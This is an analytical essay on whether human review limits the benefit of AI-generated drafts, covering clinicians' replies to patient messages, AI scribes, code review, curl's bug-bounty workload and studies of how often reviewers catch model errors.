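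The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. If the 19.4% is a share of replies, clinicians answered 20 of every 100 messages and started about 4 of those replies from a draft. At 24 seconds each, the 4 drafts saved about a minute and a half. Glancing at each of the other 96 drafts for one second would have taken just as long. The researchers suggest generating drafts only for messages where they are likely to help.

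In *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital paperwork, Wang and Wang (2026) report a separate pilot with 38% use, which saved an average of 13 seconds per reply. Support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians 3, which fits the Colorado nurses' enthusiasm. In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted 35 studies of drafted replies and found low use in the live pilots, edits to nearly every draft and inconsistent savings. Most of the live pilots used GPT-4, so they are a poor guide to how clinicians would treat drafts from a current model.

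### The Dartmouth study and its headlines

In July 2026, a much larger study seemed to show that drafts create more work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reported that physicians may spend more time editing drafts than writing replies themselves. JUCM's *Clinicians Rewrite Vast Majority of AI-Drafted Portal Messages* repeated this and added that the best models cut expected editing by 25–26%.

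Both describe the same paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026). It uses 146,000 past conversations between patients and clinicians, nearly all as training data. No clinician in the study edited a draft to send to a patient, and nobody measured time. The hospital network did not let the researchers use their models on live messages.

Instead, the researchers had models draft replies and compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written. They measured the share of the draft that matched the clinician's reply (P) and the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained (R). Their score is the harmonic mean of the two:

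score = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is 1 if the clinician would change nothing and 0 if she would have to delete everything and start again. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret it as the expected reduction in editing work, assuming that deleting and adding text take the same effort. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with guidance on what a good reply contains, had a P of 0.20 and an R of 0.43, and scored 0.26 on average. Its drafts therefore contained about two fifths of what the clinician wanted to say, along with a lot that she didn't.

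The 26% cut compares editing a draft with starting from a blank page, and it leaves out the time needed to read the draft and decide what to delete. A draft could reduce editing by a quarter and still take longer overall. The effect on total time is unknown, and Dartmouth lists measuring it as future work. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, guesses that clinicians would gain much only if they had to edit less than 30% of a draft.

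The score is also strict. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored only 0.24. A colleague's reply would have been about as useful as the best model's, which suggests that much of the editing reflects differences between clinicians rather than mistakes by the model. However, the 26% comes from 100 partly synthetic messages. The researchers also tested 300 real messages but kept them away from commercial models for privacy. On these, small models running on a secure server averaged 0.14 at best.

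The difference in content between the drafts and clinicians' replies may be the more useful finding. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the small models, without special guidance, did so in 2% of drafts. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux reported constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require some change in diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The draft didn't help the physician think of that question, which was most of the work of replying.

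### Less effort in the same time

Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long. One of their clinicians said the drafts helped with "translating my medical understanding into patient-facing language", which the clinician had never noticed doing. The clinician still has to decide what the patient should do, but the draft provides a kind opening. In another live pilot, 72% of the clinicians surveyed thought drafts could reduce their mental load, but only 41% thought they could reduce time in the inbox.

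Some of the time saved may also have gone into longer replies. In Groningen, replies that kept a good part of the draft had a median of 54 words, against 34 for those written from scratch. If patients value the extra words, clinicians are writing better replies in the same time, but if the words are padding, patients and clinicians just have more to read.

The evidence that the drafts eased the burden on clinicians is weaker than the evidence about time. A 14-point drop in task load is surprisingly large for a tool that clinicians used in about one in seven replies. The Stanford pilot had no control group, fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys, and Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's novelty may have improved the scores. Some of the effect is probably real, though, since clinicians in several pilots reported something similar.

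Hospitals can't recover the time spent on review by sending drafts unread. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 100 invented messages from cancer patients, with simulated records, and radiation oncologists assessed the drafts. Hu and colleagues report that about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited. That figure is for an older model and seriously ill patients, so the rate for routine messages today is probably lower. But even 1% would be too many to send unread, so the only options left in the cost model are review and writing by hand. Researchers have planted errors in drafts to test how many harmful ones a busy clinician would stop.

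### AI scribes

Clinicians have more readily adopted AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft a clinical note that the clinician has to check and approve. *Large Language Models in Surgery* calls this perhaps the most widely adopted use of language models in health records. In one European health system, 1,295 clinicians generated 236,153 notes, according to *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026), a study whose authors include staff of a scribe company.

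AI scribes saved clinicians a modest amount of time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a 24-week randomised trial from 2025 in which 66 practitioners received a scribe at different times, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Time spent on notes fell by about 22 minutes for every eight hours of patient time. Wang and Wang describe a small randomised trial with paediatric specialists that found no significant change in note time, although the clinicians liked the scribe and reported less burnout. In a larger, non-randomised study of 8,581 clinicians at five institutions, those who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*.

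How much time an AI scribe saves depends on what it replaces. In one emergency department, physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes per adult patient when they had an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes when they had a human scribe.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 physicians to rate 356 notes that an AI scribe had drafted for them. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the notes and fabrications in 11.5%, and judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. Other studies have reported fabrication rates of around 1–3%, and *Beyond human ears* attributes much of the spread to differences in what each study counts. Fabrications include examinations that never took place.

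*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a 16-week Australian trial with 100 clinicians. Of the 43 who answered the survey, 47% had seen fabrications, such as drug allergies or blood pressures that nobody had mentioned. That is a share of clinicians, so it can't be compared directly with the American study's finding that 11.5% of notes contained a fabrication. The median clinician used the scribe twice a week, or for about 32 notes over the trial. At the American rate, about 98% of clinicians with 32 notes would have received at least one fabrication. At a rate of 2%, about 48% would have. So either the Australian scribe fabricated much less often, or its users missed many of the fabrications.

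### A reviewer who was in the room

The clinician who checks a scribe's note was at the consultation, so she may well notice from memory if it records a blood pressure that nobody took. To check a reply to a patient's message, she has to find the facts in the record and then decide what the answer should be. A note is also longer than most replies, so a draft can save more writing. Clinicians in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* typically spent 7 to 9 minutes on notes per appointment before they had the scribe, whereas the San Diego physicians wrote a typical reply in 70 seconds. The trials don't separate these two explanations.

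A small randomised trial in Kyoto gives some support to the first. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, 17 physicians wrote discharge summaries and referrals for six simulated patients. Those who edited a model's drafts finished the summaries about a minute sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, and took longer on the referrals.

Having been at the visit helps clinicians less when a draft lacks something nobody said aloud. Clinicians in the Australian trial had to add details from a patient's history, and findings that they had described to the patient only in general terms. Clinicians can also forget what was said. In the study of note times, half of the visits stayed open in the record for more than 17 hours even with the scribe, so a clinician may be checking a note the day after the conversation. One Australian doctor found a passage in a note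 and could not remember whether the discussion had taken place. The doctor said the scribe was supposed to save time, but double checking "could take just as long as if you were writing it yourself".

It is also unclear how carefully clinicians read the notes. In the American error study, they changed a median of 9% of the text. Wang and Wang point out that a low figure like this can result from good drafts, superficial review or automation bias, and the amount of editing alone doesn't show which.

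## Has human review become the limit in software and research?

A clinician who checks a drafted reply would otherwise have written it herself, so the time she saves on writing may make up for the time she spends reading. Programmers mostly review each other's code, so when a language model writes it, the author saves time but a colleague still has to read it.

Programmers practiced *code review* long before models could write code. Someone who wants to change a shared program submits the change as a *pull request*. A colleague reads it, then approves it, asks for corrections or rejects it. After approval, the author merges the change into the main copy of the program, and it eventually reaches users.

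*Agentic Code Review* (2026), an essay on the engineer Addy Osmani's website, argues that reviewers used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. A coding agent, a model that edits files and runs programs by itself, can write a thousand lines before a person can read a paragraph. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and has since reached 75%. Google says human developers review this code.

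### Volume, waiting time and defects

The largest dataset comes from Faros AI, a company with a commercial interest in the subject. Its March 2026 report compared periods of low and high AI use among 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. According to the summary in *Agentic Code Review*, developers merged considerably more changes in periods of high use, but the median review took more than five times as long and incidents per change more than tripled. Agents' changes were also 51% larger on average.

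Average review time only about doubled, so reviews that used to be quick must have slowed down far more than long ones. Review duration also normally includes waiting. A change that waits two days and then gets 20 minutes of attention counts as a two-day review, so the increase doesn't mean that reviewers read five times as carefully, or even that they spent more time reading.

Faros also found a 31.3% rise in changes merged without any review. The essay treats this as the most worrying figure because no one decided to stop reviewing. The rise could be in the number of unreviewed changes or in their share of all changes. If it is in the number, the share may have fallen, since developers were merging more changes overall. If it is in the share, its importance depends on the starting level, because a rise from 10% to 13% would matter much less than one from 40% to 53%.

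Faros also cannot show that AI caused the changes, because it did not assign teams to use AI at random. A team may adopt agents because it has lost staff or faces tighter deadlines, and either would also slow its reviews.

CodeRabbit, which sells an automated reviewer, examined 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI as in those written by people alone. Some of that difference may be because the AI-assisted pull requests were larger. If they were 51% larger, as in the Faros data, they had about 13% more problems per line.

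Another company, GitClear, found that daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users, but were only about 12% more productive than they had been a year earlier. The essay combines these figures to conclude that reviewers must read four times as much code for a tenth more value, even though the first compares daily users with other people and the second compares them with themselves a year earlier. Daily users may have written more code than their colleagues even before they had AI, in which case AI has increased the amount of code to review by much less than a factor of four.

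Academic data are less dramatic. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort*, a January 2026 study that the essay describes, covers 33,707 pull requests written by agents. About 28% were merged almost instantly, and these were mostly small, well-defined changes. Agents often abandoned the others after a reviewer gave subjective feedback. In a companion paper, reviewers had abandoned 38% of the agents' rejected pull requests. Many of the rejected pull requests may therefore have failed because nobody finished reading them. That fits a shortage of reviewers, but without the same figure for pull requests written by humans, it can't show that agents caused the shortage.

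Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes how the shortage affected one Google team. After working with an agent on a dashboard for days, she submitted a change too large for one reviewer to grasp. When the team split it up, the first piece couldn't be merged without the second, which needed the third, which was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. By the end of the week, the main copy of the program was broken. Boonstra also saw developers start to click "Approve" reflexively when agents asked for permission too often.

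Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code by then, but the lab saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The 88% figure is good evidence that people were still involved in most changes, but it doesn't measure how many changes people reviewed. A developer can steer an agent without reading the finished code, and a colleague may well have read the other 12% before it was merged.

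### curl ends its bug bounty

The best-documented case is curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has about thirty billion installations. A serious security flaw could do enormous damage, so the maintainers feel obliged to examine every report of one. From April 2019 the project paid people who found real flaws, typically $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a severe one.

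In the first five and a half years, curl received 477 reports. About 15% described real vulnerabilities and 65% described nothing wrong at all. The bad reports did little harm then, because the team could dismiss most of them in a few minutes.

Language models made bad security reports longer and more convincing. By July 2025 curl was getting about two reports a week. A fifth were what Stenberg calls "AI slop", and only about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for at least half an hour, and sometimes up to three hours. Some members had only three hours a week for curl.

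At a 15% success rate, the team had to read about seven reports to find one vulnerability, and at 5% it had to read 20. Even if three people spent only half an hour each on a report, the time needed to find one vulnerability rose from about 10 hours of work to 30. The senders could have checked their reports first, but they lost almost nothing if a report was wrong and earned money if it happened to be right. They had the same incentive as the firms Catalini and colleagues describe, which release output unchecked because other people bear the loss.

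Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the curl project would stop paying bug bounties on 31 January 2026. He gave AI slop as one reason. He also complained that reports without obvious signs of AI had become worse, and that many reporters would argue at length for a finding but wouldn't help to fix it.

AI alone can't explain the flood of reports to curl. HackerOne, the platform that handled them, compared curl with other open-source projects. The number of reports to Ruby, Node and Rails had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly, although reporters could use the same models on them. Stenberg suspects that money was a large part of the reason, but those projects also paid bounties, and he says he doesn't know why curl was affected more.

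Reports dropped substantially once the payments ended, then rose again. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that from March they arrived about twice as often as in 2025, that almost all were written with AI, and that 15–16% identified real vulnerabilities. Many of the others identified ordinary bugs. Maintainers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

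Better reports made the workload heavier. If 5% of reports are valid, two a week yield one real vulnerability every ten weeks. Seven a week with 15% valid yield about one a week. For each real vulnerability, the team must confirm the flaw, judge its severity, write a patch, find when the bug entered the code and publish an advisory. In *The pressure*, written when curl was getting more than one report a day, Stenberg said he spent almost all his time on reports and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

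The maintainers responded by limiting what they would accept. *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that they would handle no vulnerability reports in July. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the result as "fine" and says the pause may have been the project's best decision in a long while. But if outsiders found flaws that month, the maintainers did not hear of them until August.

The relief didn't last. In his weekly letter of 24 October 2026, Stenberg described several days with about ten new reports each. Even at an hour and a half of combined work per report, that is about 15 hours a day. From 26 October, the curl project asked people to post all but the most serious reports publicly, where outsiders could help assess them (*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below that threshold. Stenberg concedes that each report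 still takes as much work and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit a known flaw.

People often advise Stenberg to ignore the slop. He replies in *ignore the slop* (2026) that slop has practically disappeared since the spring, and that ignoring real flaws because AI found them would leave users vulnerable. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes a single automated email that brought 45 more claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November. The email came from a scanning service that Anthropic runs and that curl had asked to join. The service rated 44 of the 45 as low severity and suggested patches for many of them.

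Human labour limits how fast curl can deal with AI-written reports. Fabricated reports made the problem worse in 2025, but getting rid of them didn't solve it, because accurate reports also take time to read and lead to more work.

### Amazon and the sign-off rule

Amazon is a more doubtful example. On 10 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company would make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes after a series of outages. Ars Technica carried the story as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which quoted an internal meeting's briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors behind a "trend of incidents".

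Amazon publicly denied most of this. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI were "false". It called the cause of the one incident "unrelated to AI", on the grounds that its systems had let a user's error spread too far. The systems may have done so, but the engineer involved had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

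*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) compares Amazon's denial with the leaked documents. The retail site had four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that prevented shoppers from checking out. The Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing document, and the later one no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store.

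Treadwell's note and Amazon's denial can both be true, because a company can slow down changes to its checkout system without a special rule for AI. Amazon may have increased scrutiny, but the claim that it ordered senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes comes from reporting that it flatly disputes. In February, Amazon had already disputed reporting on an earlier disruption at AWS, its cloud business. GeekWire reports that Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, an error it said could happen with any developer tool.

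Job cuts are another possible cause of the outages. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, and a company with fewer experienced people may make more mistakes whether people or AI write the code. The leaked notes don't contain enough to separate that effect from the effect of AI, and they don't show that reviewers had run out of time.

### Scientific papers and untested hypotheses

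Scientists face a similar problem in peer review, where researchers read other people's papers, usually without pay, before a journal or conference accepts them. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, reportedly received 23,918 submissions in 2026. At three reviewers per paper, that is almost 72,000 reviews. Such conferences were growing quickly before models could write papers, so it's unclear from the total how much of the reviewing work is due to AI.

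*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) gives more direct evidence. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, stopped accepting survey articles that had not already passed peer review elsewhere, because people could now write surveys so quickly with AI. Ma also cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews at a major AI conference. If the reviewers didn't check what the AI wrote, those reviews involved no human judgment of the papers.

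Ma's main argument is that AI has removed much of the effort of writing a plausible paper, but a reviewer still has to find each claim, locate the evidence for it and work out what the authors assumed. Writing such a paper used to take expertise and months of work, which discouraged people with nothing to report.

Ma doubts that better models will solve this, because people who profit from long publication lists can keep using bad ones. He proposes that authors submit a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that lists its claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and shows which ones support or contradict others. The idea comes from mathematicians who split long proofs into small steps before a computer checks them. Authors would lay out the argument once so that later readers would not each have to reconstruct it.

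Whether a blueprint saves time overall depends on how many people check the paper. If it takes ten hours to make and saves each checker one hour, it takes ten checkers to make up the time, and many papers never get that many careful readers. Authors could have a model draw the blueprint in minutes, but then producing a paper still wouldn't take the effort that used to deter empty ones, and the blueprint would need checking too. Ma has built a prototype but doesn't claim that it makes checking faster. He also relies on tests in which automated checkers missed most serious errors, and models have improved since then.

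Checking a scientific idea involves more than checking a paper. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

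That is plausible, but the survey measures what scientists believe about their own backlogs, and a third of them reported neither growth nor shrinkage. Much of the backlog is probably waiting for experiments. A biologist with 40 ideas and a laboratory that can test five needs more equipment or staff, and faster reading won't help her much. A longer list can even help if she can tell which five are most promising.

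### Merging code with less human reading

Software teams can screen code with automated tests that take minutes, an option that biologists mostly lack. When curl ended its bounty, Stenberg said that AI-written pull requests had caused few problems there. About 200 automated jobs check each one, and no maintainer has to look at it until they all pass. The team had no such filter for vulnerability reports, which are prose. But by October he was seeing a steep rise in pull requests written with AI, some of poor quality, and he suspected that some contributors didn't understand the changes they had submitted. The project now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time.

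Automated reviewers also do some of the reading. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, says that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews there. *Agentic Code Review* describes an engineer who ran four such tools on the same 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 places in the code, 93.4% of which were each flagged by only one tool. With so little overlap, either each tool missed many real problems or many of the warnings were false.

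Some developers have largely stopped reading code. Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who now works alone, merges about 40 pull requests a day from 20 to 30 agents. He writes detailed plans, and an automated gate checks the code before it merges. The essay calls this approach reasonable for a solo developer but warns against copying it on a large system with many users. Its author lets agents sort incoming changes by risk, reads the high-risk ones carefully and makes every merge decision himself.

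Where teams still require human approval, some of the delay comes from problems that predate AI, such as working across time zones. Boonstra's colleagues lost up to 12 hours at a time waiting for reviewers in other time zones. They now approve some changes on condition that the tests pass, which removes the wait without anyone having to read faster. A team that measures only how long its pull requests stay open can't tell this kind of delay from a shortage of reviewers.

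Short waiting times can also be misleading, because a cursory review doesn't delay a pull request. Anthropic says that its automated reviewer raised the share of the company's pull requests that get a substantive review from 16% to 54%. Before that, about five in six had received little more than a glance.

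## How many of a model's errors do reviewers catch?

In April 2025 Biro and colleagues published a test of how well doctors check drafted replies to patients. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply, and asked them to edit the drafts before "sending" them. Four drafts contained planted errors. The physicians missed 66.6% of the wrong drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one physician corrected all four.

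Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in the four drafts. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Between 35% and 45% sent the flawed drafts unedited.

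If at least 65% of the physicians missed the error in each wrong draft and at most 45% sent that draft unedited, then at least 20% edited it and still left the error in. So a hospital can't conclude from frequent editing that its clinicians are catching mistakes.

Afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 90% that they were trustworthy, although 22% of the drafts they had just read were wrong. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate stops looking too early. If reviewers catch a third of the errors, review can be the cheapest choice only if reading a draft costs less than a third as much as writing the reply.

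The sample was small, and all the physicians worked for one hospital system. If 13 of 20 people miss an error, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The physicians also knew that no real patient was waiting, which may have made them less careful, though people in a study sometimes take more care than usual. The bigger problem is that everyone worked from drafts. Doctors sometimes miss emergencies when no model is involved, and the study can't show how many of the 15 would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

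### Rare errors and fluent text

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* explains that automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. People may follow wrong advice, as when a physician sends outdated vaccine guidance. They may also fail to act because the system didn't prompt them, as when a draft doesn't mention that a child needs urgent care.

One likely reason, suggested by Biro and colleagues, is that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, reviewers would catch a smaller share of a better model's errors. But a large enough improvement in the model would still reduce the number of errors released. For example, if the share of wrong drafts falls from 10% to 2% and the catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, the share of released drafts that are wrong drops from 4% to 1.4%. Even if the reviewers stopped reading altogether, it would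 be 2%. The study used a single error rate, so it can't show how much vigilance falls as errors become rarer.

Fluent text may also give readers no reason to stop and check. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence from 308 members of the public, who were asked difficult yes-or-no questions and shown a model's answers, half of which were wrong. People rejected wrong answers 16.7% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 30.3% of the time when it contradicted itself, so most still accepted the contradictory ones. One such explanation stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for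 Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the higher rejection rate may be due to those questions being easier.

Neither problem is specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Reviewers also miss many errors when no model is involved. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted.

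The effort needed to check an answer probably has a large effect on how many errors reviewers catch. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians rejected about three quarters of the false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. That is roughly twice the catch rate for the drafted messages. A trained reader can quickly check the computer's diagnosis against the heart tracing, whereas a physician had to work out what was wrong with the child to catch the ketoacidosis.

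### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Researchers had measured automation bias in medicine before language models became common. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

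When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. Those last three figures are catch rates as defined here, because the radiologist had to reject the suggestion and also find the right category.

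The fall from 80% overstates the harm, because a correct suggestion can help a radiologist who would otherwise have been wrong. A comparison with unaided reading would be fairer. The estimate for very experienced radiologists is also uncertain because there were only five of them, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than a system in clinical use would have, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

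A smaller experiment, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases, did compare readers with and without AI. Sánchez reports that, among cancers the AI had failed to mark, the median reader detected 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have treated unmarked areas as safe.

AI can still help overall even when it causes errors like these. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and false alarms did not increase. Some of those radiologists probably missed cancers because the AI had missed them, but the AI helped them find more than enough others to make up for it.

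### Fewer errors with a model than without one

The best evidence that doctors can work well with a fallible language model comes from a randomised trial of AMIE, an experimental medical system that Google built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which used the records of 107 real patients whose doctors suspected an inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with AMIE and one without. Both could see the written test reports and the raw data, such as heart scans. The cardiologist with AMIE also received its draft assessment and could ask AMIE questions in a chat window. Specialists in inherited heart disease then judged the finished assessments without knowing which doctor had used AMIE.

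The specialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments that cardiologists wrote with AMIE and 24.3% of those they wrote alone. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. The specialists preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and called the rest ties. The assisted assessments were better mainly in their plans for treatment and further tests. The specialists had no clear preference between the diagnoses.

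The cardiologists who used AMIE reported a fabrication that was probably clinically significant in 6.5% of cases, or seven of the 107. In one case, AMIE described excess muscle strands in the heart's main chamber that did not appear in the imaging report. When the cardiologist questioned this, AMIE corrected itself. (That alone would be weak evidence of an error, because models often change their answers when someone challenges them, as Kim and colleagues note. The cardiologist could check the report.)

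O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists identify most of the fabrications. The trial doesn't establish this, because the seven cases are the ones cardiologists noticed. Nobody planted errors or independently counted the fabrications in AMIE's drafts.

The specialists' judgements give a rough range for the cardiologists' catch rate, assuming that the specialists found all the remaining errors. They found significant errors in 14 of the assessments that cardiologists wrote with AMIE. If AMIE caused all 14 and the cardiologists corrected the seven fabrications they reported, the cardiologists caught 7 of 21 errors, or a third. If AMIE caused none of the 14, they caught all of its errors. So even the catch rate in Biro's study would be compatible with this successful trial.

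Doctors who miss most of a model's errors can still produce better work with the model than without it, if the model is accurate enough. Suppose a reviewer catches one third of the wrong drafts and adds no new errors. The share of wrong assessments after review will be below the unaided cardiologists' 24.3% as long as fewer than about 36% of the drafts are wrong. Biro and colleagues measured how many errors get past a reviewer, while O'Sullivan and colleagues measured whether the final work was better than a doctor's own.

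The conditions also favoured the cardiologists. They had to complete a full assessment of their own, and they could check AMIE's output against the raw tests. In one case, AMIE's output described two measurements of heart function as contradictory, but the cardiologist found in the chart that the patient had been treated between them. The physicians in Biro's study, by contrast, could send each draft unchanged.

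Time may also have made a difference. Physicians in the San Diego pilot typically read and answered a portal message in about a minute and a half, while an inherited heart disease calls for a longer look. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, time pressure and complexity as conditions that make automation bias more likely. Complexity should have made checking harder for the cardiologists, so the extra time and the raw data may have more than made up for it. But neither study varied the time available, so this is a guess.

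The cardiologists also had a reason to look for errors, because after every case with AMIE they had to record on a form whether it had fabricated or omitted anything. Expecting that question probably made them read more suspiciously. No patient's treatment depended on the outcome in either study, so concern for a real patient can't explain the difference.

Cardiologists said AMIE saved time in about half of the cases and caused delays in 19%. They knew whether they had the system, and the trial relied on their estimates, which are weaker evidence than the specialists' blinded ratings. The specialists worked at the centre whose experts had helped develop AMIE's instructions, but they were not the same people. Several of the paper's contributors work for Google.

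An older trial found no such benefit. Sánchez describes 50 physicians who worked through diagnostic cases, with a median score of 76% for those using GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have rejected good advice and others may have asked poor questions, but the trial didn't measure the reasons. Reviewers who reject correct drafts lose some of the model's value, which the catch rate doesn't measure.

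### What raises the catch rate?

The simplest aid for reviewers is a link to the source. Kim and colleagues tested whether sources and explanations help people judge a model's answer. The table shows how often participants rejected wrong answers and accepted right ones.

| What came with the answer | Rejected a wrong answer | Accepted a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 78.2% |
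| Sources | 31.8% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 79.9% |

Sources raised the share of wrong answers that people caught by ten percentage points, and also made people more willing to accept right answers. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the gain in catching wrong ones. Most drafts already contain plenty of explanation, so in practice sources may raise the catch rate by less than ten points.

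The catch rates are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. Guessing at random would have rejected half of the wrong answers. The increase in catch rates from sources is more informative than the rates themselves, though professionals checking work in their own field might benefit more or less from sources.

Participants also took longer when they were given sources, by about 11 seconds when the answer was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong. For the letters in the cost model, where a minute of review costs a dollar and 5% of drafts are wrong, the extra time would cost about 20 cents a letter. If sources raised the catch rate by the same ten points, they would be worth the extra time whenever an error costs more than about $40.

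Marking the passages where a model is unsure, to show where checking is most needed, does not necessarily make reviewers better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this with 192 people who answered medical questions with help from a model that was wrong half the time. Highlighting the uncertain words in red made people more inclined to agree with the model. They agreed 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Their accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 65.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

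Another group saw a diagram of the model's argument with an uncertainty score for each step. They opened the linked sources on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without the diagram, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Some seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The group's accuracy didn't fall measurably, so the checks they skipped may not have been very useful.

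*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the uncertainty of each passage, warns that readers may assume somebody has checked any text that isn't highlighted. The breast-screening readers appear to have made a similar assumption about areas that the AI left unmarked. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to ask a model the same question several times and see how much the answers disagree. If the model repeats a fabrication every time, this method rates it as certain, and the reviewer gets no warning.

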